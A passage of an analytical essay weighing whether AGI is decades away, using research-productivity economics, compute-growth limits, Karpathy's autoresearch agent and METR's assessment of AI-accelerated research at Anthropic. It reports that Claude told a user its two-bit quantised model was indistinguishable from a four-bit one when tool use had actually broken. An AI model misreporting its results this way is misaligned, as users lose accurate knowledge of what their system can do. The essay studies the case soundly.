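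*nanochat* takes the same idea further. Users choose the number of layers, and the program calculates the width, learning rates, length of training and other settings. At least for models of this kind, one choice replaces a five-way search that would take thousands of runs if done naively.

Some settings still don't transfer reliably from small models to large ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues warned that this applies to settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as the penalty on large weights. Karpathy found with one of his own settings that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer" and advised people to check their choices at full size. He also tuned the amount of text per training step on a 12-layer model, then found that a 26-layer model did better with twice as much. He turned this finding into a formula so that later users wouldn't have to rediscover it.

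### Why cheaper results don't bring new ones

The argument from difficulty rests on the unstated premise that the tools will stay much as they are, and this record contradicts it. The tools improved, often within about five years, though this took growing amounts of money and staff. That doesn't show that AGI is near, since cutting the cost of GPT-2 to $43 didn't bring it any closer to AGI.

The measurements also come only from tasks on which the field succeeded, since nobody can measure how quickly a result becomes easier to reproduce until someone has achieved it. Hernandez and Brown say that all of their tasks had received heavy investment and were widely agreed to have seen large progress. They expected similar rates of improvement on other tasks like these, but thought that some kinds of reasoning might gain much less from the same techniques.

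The published figures are too low in one respect, because they leave out the compute saved by the methods that first make something possible. These methods can save more than all the later refinements. Hernandez and Brown estimate that enlarging a 2013 game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo did. No chart of falling compute requirements includes that saving, because no one built the enlarged system. But developers can't schedule such savings, since they depend on someone having the idea.

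Lower costs make new ideas easier to test. A 12-layer model in nanochat trains in about five minutes, so a researcher can try dozens of changes in a day, and Karpathy found that many of the changes that improved the small model also improved larger ones. Such quick experiments should help researchers find the missing piece of AGI sooner if it shows up in small models, but they may not help much if it appears only in very large ones or needs years of interaction with the world.

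The history of games shows that a drop in the hardware needed for one task tells us little, on its own, about when a harder task will be solved. A computer the size of two large cabinets beat the world chess champion in 1997. By 2009 a chess program on a mobile phone could win a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster strength. The best Go programs that year still needed a head start of several stones to beat professionals, and it took another seven years for a program to beat Lee Sedol.

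## Whether each further advance takes more effort

The tools for building AI improved while developers were spending more on research every year. They hired more people, bought more GPUs and ran more experiments, so the record of hard things becoming easy is also a record of rising effort. That leaves room for a better argument from difficulty:

1. Each further improvement in AI takes more research than the last.
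2. Progress has stayed fast only because money, compute and staff multiply every year.
3. They can't keep multiplying for long.
4. Therefore progress will slow down, probably before anyone has built AGI.

Someone who makes this argument can agree that training GPT-2 now costs $43 and that an engineer's bad month means little. People can measure the quantities in the first three steps, at least roughly, but the fourth step also requires a guess about how much more AI must improve to reach AGI.

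### What happened in other industries

Economists have tested the first step outside AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity, which they define as

research productivity = yearly growth rate ÷ number of researchers

If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and it now takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

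Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The number grew by around 35% a year (compounded continuously) for nearly half a century. But sustaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. In a 2017 draft of their paper, they also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields and around 10% a year for the average firm in a large sample. For the United States as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by nearly half.

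One objection is that these results depend on treating steady percentage growth as normal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the draft, points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, to some 32 million times its original level. Researchers in the 1970s took chips from one unit of density to two, while their successors had to take them from 32 million units to 64 million, so it is hardly surprising that the later step needed more people.

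The objection is fair, and the progress from each doubling of research effort is a more useful measure than the fall in productivity. In the Moore's law figures, effort grew by about 6.8% a year and chip density by 35%, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density. Chips improved enormously for decades even though ideas for improving them got harder to find. So even if advances in AI take more and more research, to judge whether AGI is far off we also need to know how much improvement each doubling of research brings and how long the doublings can go on.

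### Effort and progress in one equation

Economists usually describe this process with a single equation. In the form used in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long paper from Google DeepMind, it is

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI methods, I is the research input (people, compute or both), and θ is a constant. The power λ is usually below 1 because researchers get in one another's way and duplicate work. The power β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If λ and β are both 0.5, doubling the research input speeds up progress by 41%, and doubling efficiency slows further progress by 29%.

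Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if the two effects cancel. When inputs grow at rate g, the top of the fraction grows at λg, so the bottom must grow at λg too. The long-run growth rate of efficiency is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of inputs. This means each doubling of research brings λ/β doublings of efficiency, or about 5 in the case of Moore's law.

In an industry where λ and β are both 0.5, the ratio is 1, so if research inputs double every year, efficiency does too. If investors then lose patience and inputs grow by only 20% a year, efficiency growth will eventually fall to 20% a year as well. It will fall slowly, because the laboratories keep the researchers and GPUs they already have. Five years after the change, efficiency is still growing by 41% a year, and after ten years by 30%.

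The table shows how long the industry takes to reach a given improvement, counting from the day input growth falls.

| Improvement in efficiency | If inputs keep doubling | If input growth falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 24 years |

The slowdown delays AGI by less than two years if AGI needs methods ten times as efficient as today's, and by fourteen years if it needs methods a thousand times as efficient. So the slowdown puts AGI "decades away" only if it was already some distance off, and nobody knows how far off it was.

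Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written in late 2024, argues that the road to AGI is long. It compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific instead of a lake. People test AI on tasks that are easy to score and need little background, which are also the easiest tasks to train it on, so the tests don't reveal the remaining obstacles. Similarly, a robot that had won Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming might seem about to win everything, even though none of those sports involves playing directly against an opponent. A reader objected that several of the essay's examples, such as sorting out a struggling team at work, mostly need access to email and some authority, which seems right for some of them. The general point still holds, but if nobody can see how far away AGI is, it could also be close.

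### Estimates for AI

To estimate λ/β for AI, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, is the most recent attempt. It pools four estimates of how fast efficiency improves, giving most attention to the fall in the compute that a finished model needs to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. In the pooled estimate, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07.

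He set this beside earlier estimates:

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's own estimate for AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The central figures are all fairly close to 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at about 1, assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation might affect the economy, has a default of 1.25.

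Under Moore's law, chip density grew 35% a year while research effort grew 7%, a ratio of 5. For AI, the estimated ratio is near 1. If this estimate is right, tripling efficiency every year requires tripling research every year, so AI progress depends far more on continued growth in effort than Moore's law did. This supports the second step of the argument.

#### How far to trust these numbers

The estimates are less certain than they look in the table, partly because published figures for efficiency growth differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list figures of three, 3.5 and ten times a year for language models, and Ho and colleagues estimate six. With inputs tripling each year, these give ratios of 1, 1.1, 2.1 and 1.6. Tadepalli's conclusions also depend most on the figure used for efficiency growth.

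The ratio also depends on which research inputs are counted. In the figures reported for *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year on a logarithmic scale, staff by 0.85 and research compute by 1.3. Counting only staff gives a ratio of 1.3. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, inputs grew by 1.15, and the ratio falls to just under 1.

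It also matters whether people can make up for a shortage of compute, since growth in staff and growth in GPUs may not slow at the same time. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024 in two ways and got conflicting results. One implied that labour can largely replace compute. The other implied that research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers would achieve little once the supply of GPUs stopped growing.

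The estimates may also be too high, because all the data come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some of the progress credited to better methods may have been possible only because of that growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises this problem and concludes that the ratio would be lower if compute grew slowly.

This could happen if some methods pay off only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a network design saves 10% at small scale but makes a very large training run four times as efficient. Measured efficiency would keep rising for years after the discovery because training runs were getting bigger, and would stop rising when they stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect on the estimates is small if companies measure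 their progress every few months, as he guesses they do, because runs don't grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress could be due to better training text rather than new methods. Patel and Han (2026) tested this on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined each year's published training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a tiny amount by present standards, so the split could be different for large models.

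If text matters that much, researcher headcount is a poor measure of effort. Someone has to collect, filter and increasingly generate the text, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data. If that spending has grown faster than staff, advances are taking more effort than the table implies.

### A warning from 2020

An older version of the argument's second step is about compute. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers from five areas, including image recognition and translation, and worked out how much computing power each improvement had taken.

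Thompson and colleagues first calculated how much compute it should take in theory to reduce a neural network's error. A network tends to need more weights as it gets more training examples, and the compute for training grows with the number of weights times the number of examples. At best, the error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the examples, four times the weights and 16 times the compute. They then measured the increase in practice by the hardware used. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for testing image recognition, compute had risen with roughly the 14th power of performance. At that rate, halving the error takes about 16,000 times the compute.

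The best program of the time got 11.5% of the photographs wrong. The curve implied that cutting the error rate to 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion, and that cutting it to 1% would cost $10²⁰. A second curve fitted the data about equally well and put the cost of reaching 5% at $10¹⁹. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They concluded that deep learning would have to become much more efficient or stop improving, and they hoped it would become more efficient.

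#### What happened on ImageNet

In May 2022 a Google model called CoCa brought the error down to 9%. According to the curve, that should have taken about 30 times the compute of the 2020 leader. CoCa trained for about five days on 2,048 of Google's chips, which could have done about 2.4 × 10²³ operations in that time. Thompson and colleagues had estimated that the 2020 leader used around 10²³, so CoCa used only a few times as much. Better methods had cut the compute needed by roughly a factor of ten in two years, though CoCa also learned from several billion pictures from outside ImageNet.

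Progress on ImageNet then nearly stopped, mainly because of errors in the test rather than cost. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels on the test photographs are wrong. A program that named every object correctly would therefore still score an error of about 6%. However much money was spent, a program could reach the 5% target only by reproducing some of the wrong labels. Researchers lost interest and moved on to harder tests.

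So Thompson and colleagues were right that nobody would reach 5% by adding compute to the methods of 2020. They were also right that the field would need more efficient methods, which it found, though people often remember them as predicting only that deep learning would stall. But the steep rise in compute needed for progress on one test was a poor guide to the field as a whole, because the improvements people cared about were soon in other areas.

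### How long the inputs can keep growing

The growth rates in the second step are real. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the compute used in leading training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 until at least 2024. Laboratories have roughly tripled their revenue each year, but they still rely on outside investors to pay for most of their spending.

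Growth like this has to end, and its cost shows roughly when. If chips keep providing 40% more calculation per dollar each year, expanding computing 3.3-fold annually means spending 2.4 times as much each year. At that pace, capital spending of about $1 trillion in 2026 becomes $13 trillion in 2029 and $31 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the world's current annual output. Some of the 2026 spending is for things other than AI, but starting from half as much would delay those figures by less than a year.

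Staff can't keep growing at this rate either. A laboratory with 5,000 people that grew 2.4-fold every year would have about 400,000 after five years. AI could do the research instead, but then the growth in research labour would depend on chips as well.

The third step therefore holds, and the present rate of growth probably can't last beyond the end of this decade unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. It might, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and this is already happening at individual companies. But tripling the revenue of a $13 trillion industry, unlike tripling that of a single company, would noticeably affect the whole economy.

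The physical limits on training runs look less tight than the financial ones. In August 2024 Epoch AI examined four things that could stop training runs from growing before 2030: electric power, chip production, training data and the time signals take to travel between chips. Power was the tightest limit, but it would still allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, if somebody were willing to pay for it.

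#### Anthropic's smaller training runs

In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures that count against the idea that progress needs ever larger training runs. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at release. The operation counts include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post about the announcement.

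Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Three more years of growth at 4.5-fold a year would have brought leading training runs to nearly 2 × 10²⁷ operations. Most Claude models of 2026 used a twentieth of that number or less, and they are far more capable than GPT-4. They also used less than a hundredth of the 10²⁸ operations that the 2020 curve projected for naming the objects in photographs with 5% error.

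The statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the forum post, thought Anthropic's largest models had probably used more. The company may also be unusual. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

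A larger problem is that the size of the final training run doesn't measure the effort behind an advance. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and better algorithms come out of the experiments and other research that used the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. He argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for research as its researchers became more productive, and that the extra compute explains a good part of its recent speed-up. Kaplan himself still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

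His figures therefore weaken one version of the argument from difficulty, in which AGI needs a single training run too large for anyone to afford. But progress still depends on growing inputs. If anything, the figures show that this dependence lies in the thousands of experiments behind each model. If a company had to stop buying GPUs, its experiments would suffer first.

### What would show that effort is outrunning supply

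A rise in the effort each advance takes wouldn't alone show that AGI is far off, since the effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose throughout its history. A fall in the progress made with each doubling of research would suggest it, if research were still growing as fast as before.

For example, a developer might triple its research inputs every year and see its yearly efficiency gain fall from threefold to 2.5-fold, then 1.8-fold, then 1.4-fold. Each doubling of research inputs would have produced one doubling of efficiency at first, then 0.83, 0.54 and 0.31. After three years of decline, it would be reasonable to conclude that the problems were getting harder faster than the developer could add people and GPUs. One bad year would mean little, because a large advance may have arrived a few months late.

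Outsiders can't currently do this calculation properly. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their yearly research spending, adjusted for changes in prices, and the training compute of models released since 2024. Most laboratories keep both secret for competitive reasons, which is why Anthropic's statement attracted so much attention. Public test scores are a poor substitute unless they cover many tests, because scores on any single test may flatten for the same reason ImageNet scores did.

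A slowdown in spending would provide another test, but a clear result would take years. In the worked example above, efficiency was still growing by about 75% a year one year after input growth had fallen from 100% to 20%. Current measurements are so rough that it would be hard to distinguish this from no slowdown at all. But if capabilities were still improving at the old rate four or five years after spending had levelled off, that would be strong evidence against the second step of the argument.

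## How much of the laborious work AI now does

In late 2025, Ng said he saw no way for current methods alone to lead to AGI, partly because the work was so manual. That reason holds only while people do the work by hand. Suppose a researcher used to spend a week writing the code for one experiment, and now finishes five experiments a week because an AI system writes the code. The researcher still works a full week and may find it just as tiring, so how hard people work is a poor measure of how fast the field is moving.

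### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent improves the training of a small language model. An agent here is a language model that can edit files and run commands without a person approving each step. Karpathy gave it 630 lines of training code and a page of plain-English instructions. The agent then repeats a cycle:

1. It reads the code and the earlier results, thinks of a change and edits the code.
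2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text that was not in the training data.
4. It keeps the change if the score has improved, and otherwise restores the previous version.

The experiments are comparable because each runs for five minutes. A bigger network, for example, may learn more from each word but process fewer words in that time, so the agent keeps it only if it learns more overall.

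Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that an AI agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements to training code that Karpathy had already spent a long time tuning by hand. When he applied all 20 to a larger model, the time to train it to GPT-2's level fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of the improvements corrected his own oversights, such as forgetting to penalise a group of weights for growing large.

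A person who set up and checked ten such experiments a day would have needed 70 working days, and 680 of the 700 attempts would have been disappointments. This closely resembles the late-night work that Yudkowsky's imagined practitioner complains about.

The twenty improvements together make training 1.12 times as fast, so they average about 0.6% each, which is small enough for luck to matter. If just 1% of useless changes look helpful by chance, 700 experiments will produce about seven false discoveries. The test on the larger model therefore matters more, because it measured the combined effect on a model the agent had not tuned.

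The saving was also small in money, about $5 for thirteen minutes on a machine that rents for $24 an hour. If the experiments used the same kind of machine, they cost around $1,400, which the savings would cover only after some 265 training runs. An 11% saving on a final run that costs $350 million would be worth $38 million, but nobody has shown publicly that this agent's gains carry over to that scale. Karpathy acknowledged that the work is much more complex at that scale because a leading laboratory's training code is vastly longer. But he called the remaining work "just engineering" and expected every such laboratory to have groups of agents tune small models and try the best ideas on larger ones.

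### Older automated search

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of methods for automatically designing and tuning AI models that large companies had used for years. Hyperparameter search is the simplest example. Neural architecture search goes further by having a program choose the network's design.

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a well-known method for automating the design of neural networks. For each layer of an image-recognition network, their program chose a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a width from the same four numbers, and one of four values for the number of filters, which gave it 64 options per layer. The program trained 12,800 networks, using up to 800 GPUs at once, and learned which choices tended to score well. It could not have proposed a new way to prepare the training text, because Zoph and Le had not included that among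 its options.

Irpan wrote in 2020 that even with infinite compute, someone has to write the code that turns each setting into a score, so the search covers only the dimensions that people have thought of. He suggested that models able to write code might remove this limit by adding new dimensions themselves.

Autoresearch's agent can change any line of the training code, look things up on the internet and learn from its earlier failures. Karpathy replied to critics that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison". The difference is real, but his results don't demonstrate much of it. Most of the improvements he described were better values for existing settings. An ordinary search could have found them too, but only if somebody had first listed the settings, which the agent didn't need.

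### What a clear score can miss

The same loop has worked on other software. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used it on Liquid, a program that builds web pages from templates. Willison (2026) reports that about 120 experiments made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks, even though hundreds of people had worked on it over 20 years. Willison thinks this would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 automatic tests, which could show at once whether a change had broken something.

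In another case from Willison's notes, thinner checks missed a fault. Dan Woods wanted to run a language model of 397 billion weights on a laptop with far too little memory to hold it. He had Anthropic's model Claude run 90 experiments, and the resulting version stored most of the weights in two bits each. Claude reported that its output was indistinguishable from that of a four-bit version, but Woods later found that the two-bit version could no longer use tools properly. He went back to four bits, which cut the speed from about 5.5 word-pieces a second to 4.4.

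Claude had made the model faster, as Woods had asked, but had worsened something its checks didn't cover. AI researchers face this risk all the time, because a lower prediction error is only a stand-in for the abilities they want. Autoresearch also used a small model and a single score, so it can't show how much AI helps a company that has to balance hundreds of goals.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

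The most detailed public evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, putting in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for data analysis.

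AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's own conclusion was narrower and less certain. Most of its team thought that, for well-specified tasks, the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models had probably about doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

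#### How METR reached the estimate

METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many test results into one score for each model. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

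The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on assumptions about how much harder one test is than another. Recent models have progressed more than their scores suggest if the hardest tests are further apart in difficulty than assumed, and less if they are closer together. Different assumptions about this gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

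The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 when the calculation included other developers' models. METR said this could be because the main figures understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster.

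Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the released models alone would also fit a single jump at the model called Mythos, with the old pace before and after it. The unreleased models that came after Mythos don't fit that account.

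#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, and one interviewee thought hiring was probably the largest factor. METR also believed that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

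It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. That doesn't rule out more compute for experiments, which Tadepalli considers an important part of the explanation.

One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Researchers described only "signs of life". So the doubling, if it is real, came mainly from people working with AI.

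#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, intermediate measures of progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

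This leaves readers with a weak public case and METR's word that the full case is stronger. There are some reasons to trust METR. It kept control of its conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not publish. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. But outsiders cannot check whether the unpublished evidence supports a figure of 2 better than 1.4. The most frustrating omission concerns bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that a sceptic would want to examine.

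### Why twelve times faster at work isn't twelve times the progress

In October, Anthropic's staff used emoji to answer informal polls on the company's chat system. Their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. That gain in personal speed and a twofold gain in progress may both be roughly right.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods, and AI assistance mainly affects the methods. Suppose capabilities used to rise by two units a year, one from each source. If training runs keep growing as before, methods must contribute three units a year for capabilities to rise by four.

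Researchers also need GPUs to test their methods. If labour and compute matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to √(labour × compute), so tripling that rate with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra assumes that methods improve two to three times faster, which takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to roughly ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

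Her result is close to the staff's twelve, but it's sensitive to the assumptions. If Anthropic had also doubled its compute for experiments beyond the old trend, the ninefold figure would fall to 4.5.

The bottleneck may also be more severe than her formula implies. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, considers the case where coding and other research work can't replace each other. Suppose a project takes five days of coding and five days of choosing, waiting for and interpreting experiments. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half days instead of ten, and even instant coding would only cut it to five.

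People's impressions of their own speed are unreliable too. In an early 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well and allowed AI tools on a randomly chosen half of the tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet thought afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. METR's newer data (2026) suggest that later models do speed developers up, although the trials became harder to interpret once many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier staff survey and found that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The twelvefold figure deserves little weight, and METR itself treated it as very loose evidence.

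### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's written policy for handling the dangers of its models includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes *or expects* overall progress at twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the factor-of-two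 threshold.

In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's report with the wording of the policy and thought the company had already crossed it.

The company's statement is a hedged forecast and does not confirm METR's estimate, but it comes from people who can see the unreleased models and the redacted data. A company about to sell shares has some reason to appear to be progressing quickly. But misleading investors would expose it to legal risk, and crossing the threshold draws attention to the dangers of its products.

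### Work that no program can score

Much of the evidence so far concerns tasks with clear scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its employees' regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which mostly has no clear score. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In October the two leading models met an average of 65% of the requirements.

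*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November, in which none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On average, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of test results. METR's estimate relies on a similar index, so this 17-point gap is a reason to treat the estimate with caution.

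In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This bias would ruin a loop like autoresearch if it had no outside score, because the agent would have to judge its own changes and would keep bad ones.

Epoch's tests also have limits. They cover a handful of tasks at one small organisation that studies AI but doesn't build frontier systems. They also use a pass mark, which hides improvement below it. The leading Claude model's score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, yet both models count as failing every task. That is a large gain in a few weeks if the tasks and marking were comparable.

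Nathan Lambert, who helped train the open language model Tülu 3, argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that this kind of work would hold AI research back. He wrote that researchers make progress largely by exploring the data, building intuitions and committing to large training runs on a hunch. He expected AI to be good at rapid trial and error on narrow signals such as prediction error. He thought this would make models somewhat better, but that it wasn't how anyone came to train GPT-3. As an example, he described a small set of practice texts written to teach Tülu 3 to follow instructions, which also improved its mathematics. He called this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising a score.

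Lambert gave two more reasons to expect a slow gain. The first is what Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, where each advance in understanding intelligence tends to make the next one harder. The second is that laboratories never have enough GPUs. He doubted that they would let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of GPUs that could go toward fairly safe improvements to the next model.

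His description of the work has proved more accurate than his forecast. He predicted that AI would make great progress without "an obvious acceleration", but METR's central estimate contradicts that, though its lowest estimates don't. He also relied partly on AI having made no discoveries, which is no longer true. However, METR found people and AI working together, much as he expected, and Epoch's models were weakest at the kind of judgement he thought mattered most.

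Lambert also warned that laboratories treat popular tests as training goals and pay for practice material that looks almost identical to the questions. If Anthropic did more of this after October 2025, some of the doubling in METR's index would reflect better preparation for tests. Epoch AI raised a similar doubt about its own finding that progress had sped up since 2024, noting that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. If it hasn't, the checkable part of research will keep getting faster while the rest increasingly limits the overall pace, as in Kwa's ten-day project.

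### What AI takes over and what it leaves

Unreliable training is the difficulty that AI reduces most. An agent can try hundreds of settings, repeat a doubtful result with ten random seeds and search the code for the cause of a failed run, without getting tired or bored. People still have to watch for faults that no small experiment reveals, such as the one Hugging Face noticed in SmolLM3 only after training it on a trillion tokens.

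AI does much less to reduce the expense of research, and may increase it. Once an idea takes minutes to program instead of two days, researchers want to test many more ideas, and every test needs GPUs. Some tests also can't be shortened. Karpathy's agent got through 700 experiments because each took five minutes. If each had needed a whole cluster for a week, all 700 would have taken more than 13 years. An agent that chose its experiments better would need fewer, but Epoch's results and Lambert's account cast the most doubt on AI's ability to choose well.

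When a program can score the answers, AI makes it easier to teach models one skill at a time, because it can write much of the practice material and the scoring code. Dettmers and his colleagues have already used a larger model to produce practice material for a smaller one. In fields where experts disagree about what a good answer is, somebody still has to judge the answers.

AI's effect on the search for missing ideas is the hardest to estimate. In the earlier illustration, an important idea turned up once every five years on average. If AI doubled that rate, the chance of finding one missing idea within five years would rise from 63% to 86%. The chance of finding two would rise from 26% to 59%, and of finding three from 8% to 32%. But AI would double the rate only if ideas came mainly from trying many things quickly. If they come from a researcher's hunch and a training run that takes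 months, faster coding would change these chances very little.

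## How practitioners' forecasts have fared

Nobody has finished an AGI, so someone who doubts practitioners' arguments has less reason to trust their dates than to trust an experienced builder who says a house will take a year but can't explain how he knows. The builder has finished other houses and learned how long each one took. The best available checks on practitioners' dates are how those dates have moved over the years and how well practitioners have predicted smaller things.

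### One practitioner's dates

Irpan's forecasts are useful to follow because he knew the difficulty of deep RL as well as anyone, and he has forecast AGI's arrival three times, each in a different year. His definition of AGI matches the one used here, with "almost all" work meaning at least 95%.

| Probability of AGI | Date given in 2015 | Date given in 2020 | Date given in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
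| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | | | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

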